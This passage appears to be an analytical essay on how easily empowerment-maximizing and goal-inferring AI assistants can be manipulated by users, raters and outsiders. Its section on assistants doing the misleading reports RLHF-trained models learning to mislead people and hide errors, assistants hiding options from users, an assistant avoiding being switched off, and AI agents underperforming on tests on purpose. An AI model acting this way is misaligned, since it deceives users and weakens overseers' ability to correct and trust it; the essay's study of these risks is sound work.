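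Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that matter to the people performing them. Each person's payoff is then the reward from their own demonstration, multiplied by a weight β, plus the reward from what the robot does afterwards. (This β is unrelated to how accurately people choose.) To lie, people now have to do something they like less. Fickinger and colleagues call a setting *collegial* if people obtain enough of the reward through their own actions. In the grid, the strategic person did best by being honest once β was above 100, and total welfare rose considerably.

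A simpler case shows the effect of β, the weight Ana puts on her own Saturday. Three neighbours each spend a Saturday somewhere, and the helper then organizes a group trip to the most popular place, drawing lots if there is a tie. Ana values the market at 0.5, the library at 0.4 and the beach at 0.1, and the other two neighbours go to the library and the beach. If Ana goes to the market, each place has a one in three chance of being chosen, so the trip is worth about 0.33 to her. If she goes to the library, it wins, and the trip is worth 0.4. Going to the library therefore gains her about 0.07 on the trip but loses her 0.1 × β on her own Saturday, so she honestly chooses the market if β exceeds two thirds.

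For this kind of vote, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to mislead when β is 0, and only a ninth when β is 1. (Their earlier paper gives one ninth as the share that demonstrations make safe. By the reasoning in Ana's example, it should be two ninths.)

The general guarantee has a stricter condition. If rewards never exceed M and everyone's best action beats their second best by at least γ, no method of combining the demonstrations can be manipulated once the weight β exceeds M/γ. With rewards of up to 1 and a gap of 0.1, β must be above 10. If someone is almost indifferent between their two best actions, β must be very large, although that person's lies may also be the least harmful.

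Even honest demonstrations are not enough for a good decision. In the example with one car, Ana would honestly go to the market and Ben to the beach, and the helper would never learn that both of them quite like the library. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second procedure, in which people take turns choosing an action and get the reward only for actions they haven't chosen before. Because people prefer rewards sooner, they choose their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot gives more points to earlier choices and picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its points. It may also stop early and pick any action at random.

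With M actions, the ratio of the best possible total to the procedure's average total grows no faster than √(M log M). For Ana and Ben, the procedure chooses the library about 30% of the time and yields an average total of 0.66, compared with 0.8 for always choosing the library.

Fickinger and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. In 2016, users taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because those people would have faced consequences for what they wrote.

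### People who rate answers

Rating a chatbot's answer matters very little to the rater, so β is close to zero. Most chat assistants learn partly from such ratings through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can gain by lying under two existing methods of combining feedback from diverse raters. In one example, the first rater cares only about one quality of an answer, and the second only about another. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. A wins if both raters are honest, but if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality,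 B wins and her payoff rises from ½ to ¾.

In a variant of the example, the same lie works against a method that prioritizes the least satisfied rater, because the liar appears to be that rater. A rater can gain by appearing dissatisfied, much as Ana could gain by appearing powerless.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one strategic rater claims to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody. The system then produces an answer that is almost worthless to everyone, including her, though slightly better for her than the honest result. Methods that prevent this kind of manipulation can also perform badly. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any method that always makes honesty the best choice will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit to k raters, or 1% for a hundred raters.

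Their alternative relaxes both demands. It estimates each rater's priorities separately and takes the median for each quality, with some caution about uncertain estimates. If three raters weight politeness at 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and it stays there if the third rater claims 100. Raters can still gain something by lying, but less as each rater provides more comparisons. The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the system can adjust every quality of its answers independently of the others.

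Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the exception for two outcomes. They assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and split the assistant's behaviour into many separate questions with two possible answers. If each question goes to a vote that counts only which side each person is on, nobody gains by lying.

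They also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes such a vote if raters answer without any randomness and the training questions resemble those asked later. If the answers are noisy, raters can manipulate it again. This is likely because someone who mildly prefers an answer, and would honestly choose it six times in ten, can choose it every time and appear to prefer it strongly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related incentive, which arises because RLHF implicitly adds up preferences like a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its rank.

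Another manipulation-proof rule picks one person at random and does what they want. Ana and Ben would then get 0.3 each on average, the same as when both exaggerate, so removing the incentive to lie does not restore the compromise here. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, for example when a few people feel strongly about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite.

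The loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers were still worse off than if the system had chosen at random. This also happened with ordinary RLHF and with maximizing total welfare.

In some settings, people lose less by being honest. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties' reported preferences repeatedly shape what an AI system produces, and neither can gain by misreporting. However, all of these results are about models. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices but assumed they were honest, and none of this work measured how often raters lie.

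### When the assistant does the misleading

An assistant trained on ratings can also game them, since it earns its reward when a person approves, whether or not that person is better off. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. They also cite a theoretical result by Lang and colleagues that such training can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

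Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants and not on their feedback. This claim covers only the assistant's incentives, so Ana can still mislead the assistant about the beach trip. Even those incentives are more complicated than the claim suggests.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which neither player sees everything. One of their examples supports Laidlaw and colleagues. An assistant installs software, which works half the time, and chooses whether to switch on a log that shows the result. The user can then run an experiment worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, she should not run it and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only when the software works and gets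 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore does best by revealing its own failures. More generally, an assistant never needs to hide anything from the user if it knows nothing she doesn't.

An assistant with private knowledge may have to interfere with what its user observes. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but can't tell her. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies involves such *observation interference*. They don't call it deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. In this example, she can learn from the shortened list which versions work. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can tell her what it knows, although in practice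 explanations take time and people misunderstand them.

Their second example looks more like a trick. A user has to choose between two computers that have the same type of processor, and the assistant makes one of them appear to have a different type. Her choice reveals which type she prefers, which helps the assistant with later decisions. Doing this is optimal only if she picks the computer that looks best at the time. If she can tell the assistant what she prefers, it doesn't need to mislead her.

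The third reason for an assistant to interfere is that people make mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual shows which setting is better and exactly what it is worth. A short summary shows only which is better, so she expects it to be worth 4. Under the paper's model of human error, she chooses less reliably when she sees that only 1 is at stake. She gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

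Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of two of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant's best strategy was to hide four products, which made the choice for her, even though it had less information than she did. Hiding products had a greater downside as she chose more accurately.

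A seller could exploit a goal-inferring assistant by planting a note that exaggerates how badly someone chooses, as companies might do with an empowerment-maximizing assistant. The goal-inferring assistant would then have a reason to hide most of the seller's competitors. The researchers did not test this.

Private knowledge can also affect whether people stay in control. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, an assistant that serves a perfectly rational person never has a reason to avoid her supervision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that an optimal assistant that knows things the person doesn't sometimes avoids being switched off, even by a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer to the person less.

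All of these assistants act for the person's benefit, so the results leave part of the claim by Laidlaw and colleagues standing, that an assistant that truly shares someone's goals has no reason to fool them for its own gain. It is less clear whether training can produce such an assistant. In their Minecraft experiments, the program had a record of the finished house and could reward the assistant for every block that brought the building closer to it. No such record exists of what Ana wants from her life, so designers would have to reward the assistant according to an estimate. If that estimate draws on her ratings or statements, the assistant can again earn more reward by influencing what she says.

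## Does ignoring goals make an assistant harder or easier to game?

Ana can't gain by lying about her wishes to an assistant that ignores them. In the example with one car, such an assistant would have no reason to prefer the market, the library or the beach, as long as each added the same number of options. If it picked one at random, Ana and Ben would each get 0.33 on average. That is slightly more than the 0.3 they each get when both exaggerate, but less than the 0.4 they each get when both are honest.

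A seller would also gain nothing by planting a note that Ana loves a certain brand, unless the note changed the assistant's estimate of what she can do. Some advocates of empowerment think it is much harder to game than this example suggests.

### The claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the broadest claim. It starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money, knowledge and survival, because these help with almost anything. The further ahead such agents plan, the more alike their best plans become, until nearly all follow what Cannell calls a "golden path". Empowerment is an estimate of progress along this path, so an assistant that maximized a person's empowerment would do roughly what almost any long-term goal of theirs required, without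 knowing which goal they had.

In online discussion, Cannell has said that this protects empowerment against all four forms of Goodhart's law. One contrasting example is an AI that maximizes a company's share price. It would first gather power, as almost any capable agent would, and then cause hyperinflation in the currency the price is quoted in. The share price would rise without the shareholders getting anything they wanted. Cannell expects an AI that maximizes people's options to avoid this problem, since options are useful for whatever people want in the long run.

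Cannell concedes that goals differ over short periods, and that any practical system has to approximate empowerment, which may expose it to Goodhart's law depending on the details. Cannell plays down this risk, arguing that designers are unlikely to use bad approximations because they would hamper a selfish AI as much as a helpful one. But a selfish AI that overestimates its own power finds out when its plans fail. If an assistant overestimates Ana's power, her plans fail instead, and the assistant may never notice.

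Convergence implies that people with almost any goal will seek power. The argument also needs whatever raises a measure of power to help people reach their goals, and convergence would not imply that even if the measure were perfect. The ten lamps in the warehouse gave Ana 10 bits of empowerment and nothing she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explicitly make no claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. The support for convergence is also disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much the formal theorems about convergence reveal about the danger from AI.

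The adversarial form of Goodhart's law is a problem for Cannell even if convergence is perfect. Suppose Ana and Ben want nothing except more options, so that the measure and the goal are the same. Ana still ends up with 15 options instead of 12 if she hides her car, because the helper applies the right formula to a wrong estimate of her power. Convergence makes power match what people want, but it doesn't correct that estimate.

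Convergence might even make this problem worse. The more Ana's and Ben's goals converge on the same resources, the more reason they have to compete for them and to lie. If Ana wanted only lifts and Ben wanted only help with his garden, neither would gain by claiming the other's share.

Another sceptic in the discussion doubted that empowerment would still work as an objective under heavy optimization, but thought it worth investigating. Cannell replied that the objective behind modern image generators does, and that empowerment is a simple measure that can treat the person as a black box producing outputs. The comparison with image generators is weak because they learn by restoring pictures to which their designers have added noise, so the right answer is always known, whereas nobody knows the right answer for how many things Ana could do. Treating her as a black box is also why a panel of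 encrypted switches scored 10 bits.

A commenter on Cannell's post raised a related difficulty by asking how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. People know what empowerment means in everyday cases, but that meaning doesn't settle a case like this one. The commenter suggested writing down a formula now and training AI systems on many worked examples. This would make the concept more precise, but everyone would then know what the assistant is looking for.

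### A target that everyone knows

A swindler trying to fool a goal-inferring assistant has to find out or guess what its user wants. If the user is equally likely to want any of sixteen things, a false offer of one of them will match the user's goal one time in sixteen. An assistant that maximizes empowerment pursues anything that seems to add options, so the same false offer can work whatever the user wants.

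Someone making a threat also needs to know less about the user's goals. Suppose Ana can drive to eight towns but only wants to visit one of them. If Carl threatens to close the roads to the other seven, she would lose all 3 bits of empowerment, and an empowerment-maximizing assistant may give him the van to prevent it. A goal-inferring assistant that had correctly inferred which town she wants to visit would let him close the roads.

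The goal-inferring assistant becomes the easier one to extort if Carl threatens only the one road Ana uses. She would still have seven towns, so an empowerment-maximizing assistant won't give up a van worth 1 bit to avoid a loss of 0.19 bits. A goal-inferring assistant might give up almost anything. Carl therefore needs to know Ana's wishes to extort the goal-inferring assistant, but not the empowerment-maximizing one. But an assistant that ignores her wishes will do little to stop someone who simply wants to hurt her.

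Convergence also makes it easier to pass off a self-serving assistant as a helpful one. Cannell accepts that an AI seeking power for people would begin by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would, so people may be unable to tell the two apart by their words or actions. Heitzig and Potham describe how an assistant with no bad intent could still gain more power than the people it helps. It might do research and share all its findings, some of which only the assistant could understand.

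Cannell proposes inspecting the system's internal workings, finding proofs about its behaviour, or testing it in a simulated world where the two kinds of AI start to behave differently sooner. Goal-inferring assistants that plan far ahead would need the same checks, but their everyday tasks provide some evidence, because a user can see whether she got what she asked for.

### Users with harmful aims

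Suppose Ana wants bolt cutters to rob Ben's workshop. An assistant that has no beliefs about her goals won't ask what the cutters are for, so she doesn't have to lie.

Heitzig and Potham expect inequality aversion to prevent much of this. They think their assistant would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't do so, and would be even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis, but their formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, the cutters would give Ana a fourth, and Ben would drop to 0 if she robbed him. Looking one step ahead with η = ρ = 1, the assistant should hand over the cutters only if the chance of a robbery is below 1 in 14 at ξ = 1, or 1 in 84 at ξ = 2.

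These thresholds are cautious, but the assistant also has to estimate the chance that Ana will rob Ben. When it calculates Ben's power, it averages Ana's behaviour over all the goals on her list. If one goal in a thousand involves robbing Ben and all goals count equally, the estimated chance is 1 in 1,000. The assistant then gives bolt cutters to anyone who asks, including the person who wants to rob him. Even if Ana announced her plan, a strictly goal-agnostic assistant would have no belief about her goals to revise. It might still learn from her past, because the human model can include habits, and three past workshop robberies may indicate a habit of robbing.

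Averaging over the goals on the list can also hurt honest people. If robbery were a likely step towards many of those goals, the assistant would refuse to give anyone bolt cutters, including someone who had lost the key to their own padlock.

Assistants that infer goals aren't always harder to game. In the original assistance game, the assistant shares its user's reward whatever that reward is, so a robber could be open with it about her goal. She has to lie only if the assistant also serves Ben or follows rules that protect him. In that case, the assistant can use both her stated intentions and her behaviour as evidence against her, which an assistant that ignores goals can't do.

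### One user alone with the assistant

Benavoli and colleagues showed that a single user of a goal-inferring assistant generally does best to be honest, because the assistant maximizes her payoff. This reason for honesty doesn't hold for an assistant that maximizes empowerment, which aims to give her many options when she may want just one of them, even at the expense of the others.

Suppose Ana has savings that could pay for any one of eight things, which gives her 3 bits of empowerment. She wants to give all the money to her cousin's clinic, which would be irreversible and leave her with 0 bits. With β_r = 1 and looking one step ahead, the assistant is eight times as likely to wait as to transfer the money, so it makes the transfer about one time in nine. If Ana tells it that the clinic has promised to return the money whenever she asks, the transfer no longer seems to reduce her empowerment,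 and the odds become even. She can therefore game the assistant just by making a permanent transfer look temporary, without looking poor or competing with anyone.

Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. They agree that their assistant will hesitate when asked to do something irreversible, because a delay lets the person keep the power to decide. But they argue that it will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain a goal that requires the irreversible action.

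The assistant may take years to make the payment, though. Suppose it sets a fixed waiting period for any large payment, during which Ana can change her mind and start the wait again. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month for her goals and ζ = 2, each month added to the wait lowers her power by 0.03 bits, while making the payment permanently lowers it by about 3 bits. If the assistant discounts future months by a factor of 0.9, its long-term score (at ξ = η = ρ = 1) is highest with a wait of a little over two years. If Ana calls the gift a loan, the clinic gets its money at once.

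The lie also removes some protection against fraud. A fraudster who has talked Ana into giving him her savings can tell her to describe the payment as a loan. A goal-inferring assistant would be even easier for him to exploit, because it would send the money as soon as it believed she wanted to.

Some measures of empowerment give an assistant no reason to stall. Heitzig and Potham say that an assistant using a discounted form of channel capacity would obey an order right away. The copilot that hovered instead of landing used a different approximation, so users would need to know which measure an assistant uses before they could tell whether to lie to it.

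Critics of empowerment point out that people often give up options on purpose, like a tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine or a protester who lets friends tie her to a tree. Some defenders reply that an assistant is right to resist the most extreme choices. They argue that if a brain tumour made a contented man want to die, then before he fell ill he would have wanted the assistant to stop him. This is a reasonable defence of resisting in some cases, but an assistant that ignores goals has trouble telling the man with the tumour from the protester. The protester therefore has a reason to mislead it, for example by saying that the knots are loose.

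### Hiding abilities and faking wishes

People can lie more freely about what they want than about what they can do. Most economic theory of incentives assumes that anyone can claim anything. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied situations in which the claims a person can make depend on the truth about them. For example, a person who can't drive can't show a valid licence.

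This matters because of the *revelation principle*, a standard result that whatever a designer can achieve with a complicated scheme, they can also achieve with one in which people tell the truth. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if people's claims are restricted. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that these conditions may be too restrictive, and also considers schemes in which people don't necessarily tell the truth. A helper might therefore do best under a rule that leads Ana to hide a few options, as long as the helper allows for this when dividing its help.

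*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose abilities and preferences their designers don't know. A capable agent can deliberately do badly on a test, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. The paper therefore compares abilities to certificates that the holder can withhold but not forge, and notes that preferences have no such certificates. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this to relationships that develop over time. It distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can back up, from monitoring, which gathers evidence about the agent and its behaviour.

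These papers are about AI agents, but the asymmetry seems to apply to the neighbours too. Ana has eight options and can pretend to have any smaller number, but she can't pretend to have sixteen if the helper asks to see them. She can, however, claim any of the six possible rankings of three destinations.

Testing doesn't remove the asymmetry. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) model tests that people pass with a probability that depends on the truth about them. Suppose someone who can drive passes a driving test 90% of the time if they try, and someone who can't drive passes 5% of the time. A pass is good evidence that the person can drive, because a driver who tries is 18 times as likely to pass. But a failure is worthless as evidence that they can't, because a driver can always fail on purpose. If the helper initially thought there was a 50% chance that Ana could drive, and expected her to fail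 on purpose if she could drive, her failure would raise its estimate to about 51%.

An assistant that favours the least powerful therefore rewards people for claiming they can't do things, and tests can't confirm such claims. It would be harder to fool if it rewarded people for showing what they can do, as the helper with ten driving lessons did, but it would then often pass over the people it is supposed to protect.

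The rule that people can't fake abilities holds only when somebody checks. Ana could invent a cousin with a van for Ben because the helper took her word for it. Wishes can also be checked to some extent. Fickinger and colleagues found that lying about wishes becomes unattractive when people reveal them through actions that matter enough to them. Ana would have less reason to lie about liking the beach if she had to spend every Saturday there to keep up the lie.

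| | Assistant that maximizes empowerment | Assistant that infers goals |
|---|---|---|
| What a manipulator fakes | Fewer options, an extra person, or an outcome that looks reversible (threats need no lie) | Different or stronger wishes |
| Who can gain | Rival claimants, outsiders, and a lone user who wants something irreversible | Rival users, raters and outsiders, but rarely a lone user |
| What faking costs | Almost nothing to keep quiet about a car, but a real loss to sell it | Nothing with words or ratings, but a worse Saturday where actions count |
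| How checkable the claim is | Tests can confirm an ability but not the lack of one | Tests can't confirm a wish, but costly choices are evidence of it |
| Damage in the examples | Ben has 9 options instead of 12, or Ana loses the wait that protects her savings | Ben's trip is worth 0 to him instead of 0.4 |
| Must a user with harmful aims lie? | No | Only if the assistant also protects the victim |

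The damage in the two columns isn't directly comparable, because the helper could divide twelve options between the neighbours but couldn't divide a single trip. The evidence is also uneven. Field data from Indonesia show people hiding televisions from officials, but researchers haven't measured how often people lie when they rate an AI system's answers.

An assistant that infers goals looks harder to game when it serves one person and has honest records, because that person has almost no reason to lie. When people compete, ignoring goals stops them from lying about their wishes but gives them a reason to lie about their needs, which is harder to detect. Ignoring goals is most useful where people can easily claim anything and don't bear the consequences of their own ratings.

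### Learning goals slowly

Combining the two approaches might avoid the worst problems of both. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the assistant infers what its current user wants and helps with that, but is not allowed to take any action expected to lower aggregate power in the long run.

This protects Ben from the bolt cutters if the assistant recognizes the danger, but it makes Ana's problem with the clinic worse. If the assistant counts only her, the gift lowers aggregate power from 3 bits to 0, so the rule permanently forbids a gift that the assistant would otherwise eventually make. Ana could get her way only by making the gift look reversible. If the assistant also counts the clinic's patients, the gift might be allowed because it increases their power. Ana, or a fraudulent clinic, could then invent patients. Heitzig and Potham also warn that such a constraint might leave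 the assistant with no permitted action.

Their other proposal is an assistant that starts with no idea what people want and gradually forms beliefs about it. The formula for individual power would then average over possible goals, weighted by these beliefs, instead of simply summing over them. Designers could place the assistant anywhere between pure empowerment and pure goal inference by choosing how fast it learns and forgets.

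Carl's threats show what this changes. Ana can still reach eight towns, and the assistant gradually comes to believe that she wants one in particular. (The figures below multiply the weighted average by eight, the number of goals, to keep the same scale as before.)

| Assistant's belief that Ana wants this town | Loss if Carl closes the other seven roads | Loss if Carl closes the road to this town |
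|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 (no idea) | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |

At even odds, neither threat sways the assistant as much as the worse one does at either extreme. This is an advantage, but Carl can apply some pressure with either threat, and the assistant still undervalues the only road Ana uses.

The slow learner also helps Ana with her gift. If it believes there is an even chance that she wants to support the clinic, the gift lowers her power by only 1 bit instead of 3. If it believes the chance is nine in ten, the gift lowers her power by just 0.15 bits. Ana can speed up the payment by being honest about her wishes, so she has less reason to invent a loan. But a user with harmful aims, such as robbing Ben, now has to hide them, because the assistant can learn what she wants.

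Lies about wishes become useful again, but they take longer to work. Suppose the assistant closes a fixed share of the gap between its belief and the evidence each week, and starts out giving a claimed wish a one-in-eight chance of being real. At 10% a week, a liar has to keep up the pretence for six weeks to reach even odds. At 1%, it takes 56 weeks. Few people will persist that long if the pretence means going somewhere unpleasant every Saturday. But an honest person also has to wait 56 weeks for the assistant to give their real wish even odds.

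Outsiders may not have to wait. Tenable's researchers described how a website could add false searches to a user's history. An assistant that learned from the whole history at once could take in a year's worth of false evidence in an afternoon. To prevent this, the assistant's belief would have to depend on how long ago it saw the evidence, not on how much evidence there was.

An assistant that learns slowly also corrects its mistakes slowly. If someone has raised its belief in a false goal to 90%, then at a learning rate of 1% a week it needs 59 weeks of honest evidence to return to 50%. Designers could make it forget faster than it learns, and at 10% a week it would recover in six weeks. But a rival could then keep it ignorant by feeding it contradictory evidence, which would make all of Ana's unused roads worth threatening again.

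People can also still feign need, because the assistant gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. Ana can still hide her car, and she can now also look powerless by pretending to want something she can't have. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem, called *expensive tastes*. Suppose a yacht is added to her list as a ninth goal, the only one out of her reach. An assistant with no idea what she wants still estimates her power at 3 bits. If it comes to believe there is a 50% chance that she wants the yacht most, its estimate falls to 2.2 bits, and her weight at ξ = 1 rises to 1.8 times what it was. At 90%, her weight is almost nine times what it was, although she can do everything she could do before.
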